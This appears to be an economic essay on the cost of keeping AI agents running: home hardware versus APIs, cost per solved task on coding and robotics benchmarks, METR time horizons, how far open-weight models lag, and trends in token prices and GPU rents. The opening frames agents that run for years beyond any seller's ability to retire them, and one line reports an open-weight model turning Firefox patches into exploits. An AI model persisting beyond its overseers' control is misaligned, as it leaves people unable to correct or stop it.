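A backer who buys the PC pays $8,600 upfront and then $16 to $37 a month, which is small enough that it could go unnoticed in a household's electricity bill. An agent on an API stops when its backer stops paying, but one at home could run for years because no one got round to switching it off.

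No seller can retire the model, change the terms or suspend access either. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) argues that the short lag complicates regulation, because any new capability is likely to be "widely available and unrestricted in less than a year". "Widely" may be too strong, because anyone who doesn't already own the hardware would have to buy it at November's prices.

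The agent still depends on its backer in other ways. Someone has to restart the machine after a power cut, replace a broken fan and keep the internet connection working. The backer could also sell the card. Half its November price, $3,300, would pay for a steady agent on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash for almost nine years.

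## How capable an agent does each budget buy?

A heavy agent costs about 24 cents an hour on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and $11.50 an hour on Claude Fable 5.2. But most backers want finished work, and an agent that often fails can be cheap per hour and expensive per finished job. The average price of a finished job is:

cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

An agent that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds one time in ten costs $10 per success, while one that costs $4 per attempt and succeeds half the time costs $8 per success. This calculation works only if someone can tell which attempts succeeded, and it leaves out any damage the failures do.

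### Sixty-four coding tasks

imec's *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* (July 2026) compares APIs, rented GPUs and owned hardware on the same work. The Belgian research centre took 64 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a collection of long programming problems from real software projects, and ran them on several models and machines. Claude Code supplied the scaffolding each time, and automatic tests decided whether the agent had solved the task.

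| Model | Where it ran | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | one H200 | 37.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | four H200s | 41.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | eight B200s | 63.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic's API | 62.5% |

Qwen, the model that fits on one GPU, solved about 24 of the 64 tasks, and Opus 4.8 solved 40. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched Opus but needed eight of Nvidia's most expensive GPUs. Anthropic was already selling a better model, Fable 5, so the test doesn't show that GLM-5.2 had caught up with the best models.

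imec gives the cost of a whole run of 64 tasks, which was $98 for Opus. Dividing by the number of tasks each model solved gives the cost per success.

| Cost per solved task | API | Rented GPUs | Owned GPUs, busy 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | $2.43 | $0.07 | $0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | $0.08 | $0.27 | $0.24 |
| GLM-5.2 | $2.27 | $1.76 | $1.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.45 | – | – |

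The figures for owned GPUs spread the purchase price over five years and exclude electricity and maintenance. imec also quotes $1.11 per task for GLM-5.2 on rented GPUs, but that is the rent divided by all 64 tasks, including the ones the model failed.

Through an API, Qwen cost almost as much per solved task as Opus, although it is a far smaller model. Alibaba offered no discount on Qwen's cached input, and imec notes that up to 98% of a coding agent's input can come from the cache. DeepSeek's price for cached input was so low that its API cost less than the four H200s unless the GPUs were busy 89% of the time for five years.

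DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 8 cents is a bargain for the 27 or so tasks the model could solve, but a backer who needs one of the other tasks done may not get it from this model however much they spend.

The hosted prices are also based on many agents working at once. The single H200 comfortably served 32 sessions with Qwen, as did the four H200s with DeepSeek. With GLM-5.2, the eight B200s were already three times slower than Claude Code at eight sessions. Nvidia's DGX Spark desktop could serve only one session with Qwen, at nearly a third of Claude Code's speed.

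The B200 server performed worse than a calculation from its hardware would suggest. It produced only about 175 tokens a second in total, but it would need about 300 to run the 13 heavy agents that would make it cheaper than Kimi K3's API. imec used standard settings and says tuning can sometimes double a machine's capacity, so 13 agents may be possible with tuning, but not with the standard settings.

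B200 rental prices have also risen since July. imec's figures imply about $5.30 per GPU-hour. At the late-November price of $9.52, the GLM-5.2 run would cost about $128, more than Opus cost through the API.

### When the cheapest tokens cost the most

A model with a low price per token can cost more per finished task. In *OpenRUA*, Chu, Barr and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents control of a simulated robot arm through an ordinary computer terminal. The agents had to write their own programs to find objects and move the arm, for example to put a ketchup bottle in a basket. Each model made 200 attempts at the set of tasks below.

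| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input, per million tokens | $2 | $5 | $10 | $10 |
| Success rate | 24% | 72.5% | 75% | 69% |
| Median model calls per attempt | 301 | 103 | 73 | 93 |
| Cost per attempt | $22.40 | $13.70 | $8.40 | $10.00 |
| Cost per success | $93.30 | $18.90 | $11.20 | $14.40 |

Sonnet 5 had the lowest token prices but cost more than eight times as much per success as Fable 5.1. It succeeded about a third as often, and each attempt cost 2.7 times as much because it needed four times as many calls. Sonnet's new input and output cost a fifth as much as Fable's, but an agent reads mostly cached input, which cost 20 cents per million tokens for Sonnet and 25 cents for Fable.

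Failures made this worse because Sonnet's failed attempts were longer than its successful ones. It reached the 500-call limit in 22% of attempts, none of which succeeded. Almost no attempts succeeded after about 400 calls, so a lower limit would have saved some money. More reasoning can also save money. When Chu and colleagues raised GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from medium to high, its cost per success fell from $19.10 to $14.40.

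But the most expensive model isn't always the best buy. In another set of robot experiments, *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), Opus 5 scored 81% and Opus 5.5 scored 77%, while Fable 5.1 scored 64% and cost more than twice as much as either. Scaffolding sometimes matters as much as the model. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) reports that letting GPT-6 Astra control a robot by writing code, instead of calling tools one at a time, raised its success rate from 63.1% to 71.7% and cut the estimated cost per episode from $1.63 to $0.74.

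Cost per success is misleading when a model almost never succeeds. On the 84 robot tasks in *RobotWorld* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed 16 for $9,913, or about $620 each. Opus 5.5 completed 13 at $224 each. A DeepSeek model had the lowest cost per success of the three, at $34 for its whole run, but it completed only one task.

### Long engineering jobs

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) contains 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft or speeding up a database, with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. These tasks are closer to what a backer might give an agent that runs all day. A score of 0% means no improvement on the starting solution, and 100% is the estimated best attainable result.

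| | Average score | Cost per attempt | Attempts for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 54.6% | $105.08 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44.2% | $234.63 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41.6% | $75.70 | 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 41.2% | $52.12 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39.0% | $38.65 | 25 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 13.6% | $21.16 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 12.4% | $1.37 | 729 |

These costs cover only the model, and seven of the tasks also needed a GPU. The average time limit was almost ten hours, of which Fable used 86% and DeepSeek 56%. Fable therefore cost roughly $12 an hour and DeepSeek roughly 25 cents, close to the cost of the heavy workload on each model.

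Repeating a cheap attempt has limited benefit. The best of DeepSeek's eight attempts at each task averaged 23.4%, for about $11 in total, but identifying the best attempt required the hidden grader. Even with the grader's help, DeepSeek scored less than half of Fable's average for a single attempt.

Cole and colleagues also ran six of the models with shorter time limits, down to 1/128 of the full time. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest score at every cost from about 33 cents to about $50 per attempt. For about $1.40, it scored 14.7% in 1/32 of the time limit, while DeepSeek with the full time limit scored 12.4%. Above $50, Fable did best if it had enough time.

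A backer with little money may therefore do better with a strong model that works briefly than with a weak one that works all day. The $31 a month that pays for a steady agent making 720 calls a day to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would buy about 53 calls a day to GPT-6.1 Sol, if the backer grouped them so that the cache still worked. The 720 calls are probably more useful for sorting mail, but the 53 may well be worth more for a difficult repair to the agent's own software.

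### What a time horizon measures

The most common measure of how difficult a job an agent can do is its time horizon. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, defines this in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the length of task, measured in human expert time, at which an agent should succeed with a given probability. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours.

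A two-hour horizon refers to how long the task would take a human expert, not how long the agent needs or how long it can run. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. If an agent that costs $11.50 per hour to run worked three times as fast as an expert, each hour's worth of expert work would cost about $3.80.

METR estimates the horizon by giving agents more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fitting a curve to the agents' success rates. The tasks are self-contained and have clear goals, so they resemble work a new contractor could do rather than the work of an experienced employee. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long.

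Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR (2026) wrote in January that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks, partly because models were poor at reading the screen. Estimates for a single model were uncertain by about a factor of two in each direction, and by more for the best models.

On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% chance of success therefore doesn't mean that a second try will fix half of the failures, and a backer who keeps paying for retries will often be paying for a task that the model can't do.

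### Are capable agents getting more expensive?

Agents' time horizons have grown quickly, but so has the amount of computing they use. In December 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, asked whether the longer horizons were simply the result of spending more. He wanted to know what an agent costs per hour of human-equivalent work, and whether that cost was rising.

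METR had published a chart showing how several models' time horizons grew as the budget per task increased. Ord divided the budget by the horizon at each point to get an hourly cost. For example, an agent that needed $20 per task to reach a two-hour horizon cost $10 an hour. On each curve, he then looked at the "sweet spot", where the hourly cost is lowest, and the "saturation point", where 10% more money adds only 1% to the horizon.

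At their most cost-effective task lengths, the models cost between 40 cents an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 an hour (OpenAI's o3), while human experts cost about $120 an hour. The models cost much more near their limits: Grok 4 cost $13 an hour where its curve began to flatten, GPT-5 cost $120 an hour for two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord concluded that there was moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, which would mean that agents become affordable well after METR's trend shows they are possible.

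A 2026 reply used METR's records of individual runs and reached the opposite conclusion. For each model, it selected the tasks that the model had solved and that took a person between 0.79 and 1.29 times the model's 50% horizon. It then divided the token cost of each run by what METR would have paid a person for the same task. The median for leading models was about 3%, and it did not rise from one generation to the next.

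In the same analysis, the affordable time horizon still doubled about every three months when companies were assumed to spend no more than a fixed fraction of the human cost, for limits anywhere from a quarter to 1/32.

The two results differ partly because of how Ord calculates the hourly cost. Suppose an agent solves one-hour tasks for $1 and four-hour tasks for $4, so both cost $1 per human hour. Its successes on four-hour tasks help raise its 50% horizon, perhaps to 1.6 hours, but they count only if the budget is at least $4 per task. Ord's method divides $4 by 1.6 hours and gets $2.50 an hour, although every task cost $1 an hour. In METR's data, GPT-5 solved tasks of one to two hours for a median of $1.29, while Ord's method needed a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range. According to the reply, the method overstates the hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64, depending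 on the model.

This criticism seems right, and it undermines Ord's trend as well as his dollar figures, because an error that varies so much between models could easily create a trend. Ord had also warned that the prices for OpenAI's reasoning models, which account for much of the apparent rise, were estimates based on an older, more expensive model.

The 3% figure counts only successful runs, and models probably succeed more often on cheaper tasks. A backer also pays for failures. If half the attempts fail and a failure costs as much as a success, 3% becomes 6%, or about $7 for an hour of work that costs $120 from a person. Including failed runs changed the ratio little for most models but raised it for OpenAI's early reasoning models, which were expensive even when they failed.

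The costs in the reply are also estimates. METR's data gave the total tokens per run but not how many were input, so the author used the average of each model's input and output prices. This would normally make the costs too high, since agents' tokens are almost all input and most of that input is now cached, but the author found the estimates close enough on a few runs with known costs.

Cost is therefore unlikely to stop a backer from using an agent for work within the model's time horizon. Ord's question still matters for longer work, where most attempts fail. Neither analysis covers the models of late 2026.

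### When failures add up

An agent that has to keep going for months faces far more chances to fail than a time-horizon test gives it. The simplest assumption is that the risk of failure stays the same for every hour of human-equivalent work:

chance of success = 0.5 ^ (task length ÷ 50% time horizon)

The formula fits at least one measured case fairly well. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) quotes METR's horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, as about 55 minutes at 50% reliability and 20 minutes at 80%. From the 55-minute figure, the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 18 minutes.

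*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) found no evidence in METR's public data that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. If it did fall, the formula would be too pessimistic for long jobs. The risk could also rise. *The Ineliminable Anchor* cites experiments in which earlier mistakes made later ones more likely, though much less so in a model that reasoned before answering.

Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, meaning it succeeded about half the time on jobs of that length. If the risk of failure is constant throughout a job and every failed attempt runs to the end, the amount of work a backer pays for grows very quickly with the length of the job.

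| Length of job | Chance of success | Hours of work paid for per success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 79% | 5 |
| 12 hours | 50% | 24 |
| 24 hours | 25% | 96 |
| 48 hours | 6% | 768 |

Halving the price of tokens would halve the cost of the 48-hour job, while doubling the horizon from 12 to 24 hours would cut that cost by three quarters. For long jobs, a more reliable model can therefore be worth several times the price.

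Splitting up the job helps even more. If the agent does the 48 hours of work as twelve four-hour parts and repeats only the parts that fail, it needs about 60 hours instead of 768. But someone or something has to recognise a failed part before the next one builds on it, and agents are not good at this. All fourteen models in *OWE-Bench* overestimated how well their work would do on hidden tests, by 21 points on average. One software attempt in seven passed every check the agent could see but scored zero on the hidden ones. When Cole and colleagues told agents to check their work more carefully, the scores didn't improve.

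A continuously running agent mostly does small, separate jobs, and a failed reply to one customer doesn't spoil the next. Suppose an agent with a 12-hour horizon does ten one-hour jobs a day. By the formula, about 17 of its 300 jobs a month will fail. Most of these failures just waste tokens. A few could stop the agent altogether, for example if it overwrites its memory files, spends its balance or lets its server account lapse.

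If one failure in a hundred is fatal, the agent has only a 13% chance of lasting a year without someone to rescue it. Doubling the horizon to 24 hours raises that chance to about 35%. If the backer instead keeps copies of the files and limits the agent's spending, so that only one failure in a thousand is fatal, the chance rises to about 81%. These shares of fatal failures are invented, but the comparison shows that cheap precautions could improve the agent's chance of lasting the year more than a better model would.

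Short jobs may also fail more often than the formula predicts. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally difficult for AI. Agents could do much worse at work that involves clicking through websites. If the horizon for such work were still 40 times shorter than for software, a 12-hour software horizon would correspond to 18 minutes for website work, and an agent would complete a one-hour job about one time in ten.

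### How far behind are open-weight models?

A backer who wants to host the model can't buy the best one. In December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best model overall on general tests, and somewhat further behind in some specific fields.

| Measure | Lag |
|---|---|
| Days since a closed model first reached the same score, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| The same measure, Amazon's Ergo | 177 days |
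| Epoch AI's general index, since January 2026 | 4 months |
| METR's time horizon | 4.4 months |
| Cybersecurity, UK AI Security Institute | 4–7 months |
| Understanding photos of furniture assembly | 7 months |

The first two figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which compares each open-weight model's score with earlier scores of closed models. Epoch AI measured the furniture result, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported the institute's estimate. The time-horizon lag comes from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which fitted trends to METR's data. This lag means the best closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight models.

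Mozilla also found that the horizon of open-weight models doubled every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in less than a year. But this projection is based on little data. By May 2026, METR's data included only a handful of open-weight models, the newest from November 2025.

An agent whose model lags by a few months can also get much less done. On *OWE-Bench*, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 13.6%, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 12.4% and GLM-5.3 11.8%, while Fable 5.2 scored 54.6%. The previous version, Fable 5.1, scored 29.1%, more than twice as much as any of the three. Cole and colleagues rejected tasks that leading closed models already did well, which should if anything have narrowed the gap, so the choice of tasks doesn't explain it.

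For shorter work with a clear goal, the open-weight models may be good enough. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases before users received the updates. The attacks cost roughly $1,000 each.

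## How fast are prices falling, and which are rising?

Since 2023, the lowest price of reaching a given score on an AI benchmark has fallen about 13-fold each year. But GPU rental prices rose in 2026, and the best model of November 2026 had a higher list price than the best model of mid-2024. People call all three "the price of AI", although they are prices of different things.

| Price | What stays the same | Trend |
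|---|---|---|
| Price at fixed capability | The score the model has to reach | Falls by a factor of about 5 to 13 a year |
| List price within a tier | The model's place in the market, such as "economy" | Falls by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.9 a year |
| Price of the best model | Being the best at the time | No steady trend per token, rising per task |
| Rent of a given GPU | The chip | Rose in 2026 |

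Work that cost $100 costs about $8 a year later if the price falls by a factor of 13, and about $63 if it falls by a factor of 1.6.

### The price of a fixed level of performance

In 2025, Epoch AI compared the prices of chat models on six benchmarks, using data up to March of that year. For each benchmark, it took a milestone, such as GPT-4's score, found the cheapest model that had reached that milestone by each date, and fitted a line to the logarithm of the price. The price fell 9-fold a year for the slowest milestone and 900-fold for the fastest, with a median of 50-fold.

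One milestone was GPT-4's score of 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. In March 2023, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens, counting three input tokens for every output token. In December 2024, Microsoft's small model Phi 4 scored 53% and cost 12 cents per million. The price fell 312-fold in 21 months, or about 26-fold a year. Epoch's fitted line, which also uses the models in between, gives 40-fold a year. The rate of 900-fold a year comes from a milestone with only seven months of prices, from GPT-4o in May 2024 to Phi 4 in December. Epoch was unsure whether the fastest falls would continue.

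*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year, more slowly than Epoch had found. Epoch compared prices per token and left out reasoning models. The paper instead compared the price of running the whole benchmark, so a model that needs more tokens counts as more expensive. It used prices from April 2024 to November 2025, and its main results cover only models that improved on earlier ones in either score or price.

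| Benchmark | Yearly fall (90% interval) | Competition | Hardware | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3× (2.4–11.5) | 1.15× | 1.43× | 3.22× |
| AIME (mathematics) | 11.7× (5.3–25.9) | 2.49× | 1.43× | 3.28× |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7× (0.7–32.2) | – | – | – |

The last three columns multiply to give the total. To separate them, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models alone. Anyone can host these models, so their prices should stay close to the cost of running them, leaving little profit for competition to remove. These prices fell about 4.6-fold a year on both the science and the mathematics questions. Prices across all models fell faster, and the researchers attribute the difference to competition. They assumed that hardware makes a given amount of computing 30% cheaper each year, and they call the rest of the decline algorithmic progress,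 which includes better training data and designs that use only part of the model for each token.

The accuracy of the split depends on the hardware assumption. If chips stopped getting cheaper but everything else continued, the science rate would drop from 5.3-fold to about 3.7-fold.

More recent data suggest a faster fall. Roodman and Bye's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. That cost fell by an average of 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell more slowly for games, at 7- to 10-fold a year, and faster for mathematics, at 16- to 19-fold. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a blog post from August 2026, estimates that a given level of performance cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year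 earlier.

Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a new level of performance. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series scored 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a new level falls, on average, at a rate of 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that sellers can charge a premium until competitors catch up. Gundlach and colleagues similarly found that the price of the highest range of science scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold.

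If a backer's agent does simple work that a cheap model from 2024 could already do, such as sorting mail, most of the price fall for that work has probably happened.

All of these rates may overstate how fast the cost of running agents is falling. Benchmarks mostly consist of separate questions, while an agent's bill also covers retries and checking, and someone may have to approve the result. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, a reader predicts that the price of finished, checkable work will fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year. Of the three benchmarks Gundlach and colleagues used, SWE-bench Verified is the closest to an agent's work, but their main estimate for it uses only 13 prices, and its interval includes the possibility that prices did not fall.

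### List prices within a tier

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) sorted models into economy, mid-tier and flagship, and estimated how quickly the input price fell in each group between 2020 and 2026. The economy price halved every 1.10 years and the mid-tier price every 1.55 years. The flagship estimate was 3.59 years, but time explained only 3% of the variation in price, so this is hardly a trend.

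The other two fits are also weak, with time explaining 19% of the variation in economy prices and 31% in mid-tier prices. The tiers are a bigger problem, because Du defines them partly by price. Economy models cost less than 50 cents per million input tokens and mid-tier models up to $5, so a model that becomes cheap enough moves to another tier instead of lowering the average in its own. Du doesn't apply the definition strictly either. The paper's example of a mid-tier trend starts with GPT-4 at $30, although the paper lists GPT-4 as a flagship.

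A half-life, a yearly factor and a percentage per quarter are hard to compare directly. A continuous rate, g, puts them on one scale:

price after t years = price now × e^(−g × t)

g = ln(yearly factor) = 0.693 ÷ half-life in years

Du's economy half-life of 1.10 years gives g = 0.63, or a yearly factor of 1.9. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) converts the algorithmic part of Gundlach's science estimate in the same way, from 3.22-fold a year to g = 1.17. Because the rate applies to the remaining price, a rate above 1 doesn't bring the price to zero within a year.

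| Estimate | Yearly factor | g | Price halves every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, fastest milestone | 900 | 6.80 | 1.2 months |
| Epoch AI, median | 50 | 3.91 | 2.1 months |
| Epoch AI, slowest milestone | 9 | 2.20 | 3.8 months |
| Roodman and Bye, average | 13 | 2.56 | 3.2 months |
| Roodman and Bye, after two years | 4.7 | 1.55 | 5.4 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, mathematics | 11.7 | 2.46 | 3.4 months |
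| Gundlach and colleagues, science | 5.3 | 1.67 | 5.0 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, algorithms only (science) | 3.2 | 1.17 | 7.1 months |
| Du, economy tier | 1.9 | 0.63 | 13 months |
| Du, mid-tier | 1.6 | 0.45 | 19 months |

Du's rates differ from the others mainly because models in each tier keep improving. An economy model from 2026 costs somewhat less than one from 2024 and can do far more. Du's estimate reflects only the lower price, while the fixed-capability estimates also reflect the improvement. Suppose a mid-tier model costs $3 this year and $2 next year, when a 20-cent economy model can do what the $3 model does now. The mid-tier price would have fallen 1.5-fold, but the price of doing the same work would have fallen 15-fold.

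In Du's data, GPT-3 cost $60 per million input tokens in June 2020, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much better model, cost 10 cents in February 2025. That is a 600-fold fall, or about fourfold a year, twice the yearly factor for the economy tier.

The measured price fall also depends on which models researchers include. Epoch AI followed only the cheapest model at each performance level, and Gundlach and colleagues' main results exclude models that were worse value than an earlier one. When they included every open-weight model, the yearly price fall on the science questions shrank from 4.6-fold to 1.2-fold. Someone funding an agent who picks a model without comparing prices might therefore see very little of the fall.

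*How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* notes that developers of closed models tend not to change the price of older ones, and reports only one such change in its data. A backer who keeps an agent on one closed model therefore usually pays the same price until the seller retires it, and has to switch models to benefit from falling prices.

### The price of the best model

The list price of the best model fell and then rose again. The table uses Epoch AI's weighting of three input tokens to one output token, without caching.

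| Leading model | Released | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $37.50 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | $15.00 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $7.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | $6.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | $16.00 |

Anthropic's prices also rose and fell during 2026. In February, Opus cost $5 per million new input tokens. The more capable Fable 5.1 later cost $10, and Fable 5.2 then cost $8. Prices fell quickly for models just below the most capable. GPT-6.1 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, cost at least $5, judging by The Decoder's comparison of it with Kimi K3.

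Because of caching, the cost of running an agent has fallen further than list prices. At GPT-4's original prices, the steady agent's tokens would have cost about $33,000 a month, 22 times as much as on Fable 5.2. (This compares only prices, since the agent's 50,000-token context would not have fit in GPT-4's context window.) The lower list price cuts the cost by a factor of 3.6, and caching cuts it by another factor of 6.

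Buyers are also paying less per token. Noren (2026), in *Enterprise token prices fell from about $10 to $2.50 per million*, reports figures from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, showing that the average price businesses paid the major providers fell fourfold in a year. Sellers didn't necessarily cut their prices fourfold, because the average also falls when customers move to cheaper models or get more of their input from the cache. If a cached token costs a tenth of a new one, the rise in the cached share of agents' tokens on OpenRouter between January and September would alone cut the average price of input by 59%.

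The bill for running an agent can rise even as the price per token falls. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best-scoring model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. In their example, if tokens become ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as many tokens, the cost rises tenfold. The exact rates are uncertain because each benchmark had only five to seven record-holding models. Higher spending accompanied about half of the progress over time on the science questions, but much less of the progress in mathematics and software.

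Ord has argued that these costs will persist, because developers increasingly improve their models by having them think for longer, and the buyer pays for that thinking on every task. Epoch AI replied that the cost of any particular task falls quickly once a model can do it. The reply is more relevant to a backer with a fixed job, and the data on fixed capability support it. But a backer who always wants the best model keeps paying for the newest and most expensive level of performance, so later price falls don't help much.

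### Rents went up in 2026

GPU rents, by contrast, have risen. The largest increase is in the data company Ornn's index of B200 rental prices. According to the investor Tunguz, the index was $2.31 an hour in early March and reached $4.95 six weeks later. Around the start of December it was $8.92, nearly four times the March price.

| GPU | Earlier price per hour | Later price per hour | Increase |
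|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | just under $2 (January) | $2.95 (late November) | about 50% |
| H200 | $2.03 (early March) | $3.15 (mid-April) | 55% |
| B200, Ornn | $2.31 (early March) | $8.92 (around 1 December) | 286% |

The 50% figure is approximate because the H100's January price comes from the technology site Digital Citizen and its November price from EconoTimes. The H200 prices come from Tunguz, who gives the difference in rent between the H200 and the B200. The H200's price probably kept rising after April. Akash Network (2026), a computing marketplace, quotes a median of $4.47 in August, although this is an advertised price.

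Ornn's figures may overstate the increase for the B200, because other sources give a much higher price at the start of the year. Digital Citizen puts it at just under $5 in January, rising to between $5.50 and $5.80 later in 2026. SemiAnalysis put it at $6.62 around the start of December, which would be about a third above the January price. The B200's rental price has clearly risen, but the increase could be anything from a third to almost fourfold.

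Prices seem to have risen because demand grew faster than supply. In April, Tunguz (2026) reported that the cloud company CoreWeave had raised its prices by 20% and extended its minimum contract from one year to three. OpenAI's chief financial officer said the company was giving up projects because it lacked computing power. Tunguz also links jumps in B200 rental prices to major model releases. This is plausible because new models attract new users, but companies released models so often in 2026 that many jumps would have come close to a release anyway.

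Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computing performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023. That figure covers chip purchases, and the growth comes from buyers moving to newer chips. Someone who rents the same H100 all year pays a rising rent for the same performance.

### How tokens can get cheaper when GPUs get more expensive

The cost of a token on a rented GPU depends on two numbers:

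cost per token = rent per GPU-hour ÷ tokens per GPU-hour

The cost per token falls only if the number of tokens a GPU processes per hour grows faster than its rent. Suppose a GPU rents for $2 an hour and processes 4 million tokens in that time, so a million tokens cost 50 cents. If the rent is $3 a year later and the GPU still processes 4 million tokens an hour, a million tokens cost 75 cents. At 6 million tokens an hour, the cost per million is 50 cents again, and at 12 million it is 25 cents.

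Capacity to run agents can grow because of better chips, better server software or a smaller model that does the same work. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li measures the effect of better chips across the world's stock. The chips' capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their computing power, usually measured in calculations per second, grew only 2.6-fold. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) also accounts for memory and the connections between chips, which often limit how fast an agent's model can run.

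Dividing 4.6 by 2.6 gives 1.77, so each unit of computing power could do 77% more agent work than a year earlier. If rent per unit rose by less than 77%, the average cost per token could still fall, even with the same models and software. The H100's increase of about 50% would be under that limit, but the nearly fourfold increase in Ornn's B200 index would far exceed it.

However, this is an average over a changing stock of chips, and the improvement comes largely from newer ones. Customers who keep renting an H100 don't get the 77% improvement, while those who move to a B200 pay more for a faster chip. At EconoTimes' late-November prices, the B200 has to process at least 3.2 times as many tokens as the H100 in the same time to cost less per token.

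Better models offset at least part of the rise in rents on every chip. If algorithmic progress continued at the 3.2-fold yearly rate that Gundlach and colleagues estimate, the same work on an H100 would cost a little under half as much after a year, even if rent rose 50%. For the B200, the result depends on which rents are right. In the nine months from early March, progress at that rate would make the work 2.4 times cheaper at constant rent, but Ornn's rent rose 3.9-fold, so the same work would cost about 60% more. If the B200 already cost almost $5 an hour in January, its rent less than doubled, and the same work would cost less.

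Token prices kept falling in 2026 while chip rental prices rose, probably because API sellers can move to newer chips, keep them busy with other customers' requests, and replace the model with a more efficient one. Sellers can also accept a lower profit for a while. An API customer sees the combined effect in one price.

### Which trend applies to which backer

| What the backer does | Price that matters | Cost after a year of work that costs $100 now |
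|---|---|---|
| Switches to the cheapest API model that can do the job | Fixed capability | $8–21 |
| Moves to each new economy or mid-tier model | List price within a tier | $53–64 |
| Stays on one closed model | That model's list price | about $100 |
| Always uses the best model | Price of the best model | unpredictable, possibly over $100 |
| Rents an H100 | Rent of that GPU | $46–150 |
| Owns the machine | Electricity and repairs | about $100 |

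The $8 figure is based on Roodman and Bye's average rate of price decline, and the $21 figure is based on their rate for a level that models reached two years earlier. The backer has to find a suitable cheaper model, test it and switch, perhaps several times a year. An agent could in principle do this itself if it were allowed to choose its own model, but a bad choice could leave it unable to do its job.

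The range for the H100 depends on whether the backer can use the extra capacity. If rents rise by another 50%, the monthly bill goes from $100 to $150, whichever model the machine runs. A more efficient model cuts the cost of the same work to $46 only if other agents use the time it frees up, or if the backer can move to a smaller GPU. With one agent on the machine, it mostly adds idle time.

Falling token prices and rising rents don't change the bill for an owner who has already paid for the hardware. Algorithmic progress gives the owner a better agent for the same money, as long as the new model fits in the machine's memory. It also keeps lowering the price of the API the owner could have used instead, which makes the purchase look worse in hindsight.

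### What could slow or reverse the fall

The clearest threat to falling prices is a shortage of computing power. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) estimated how many tokens the world's main Nvidia Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters. The estimate is based on how long the chips would take to do the calculations and to move data in and out of memory, adjusted to match 111 real test runs.

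| Input tokens per request | Output tokens per second, all chips |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
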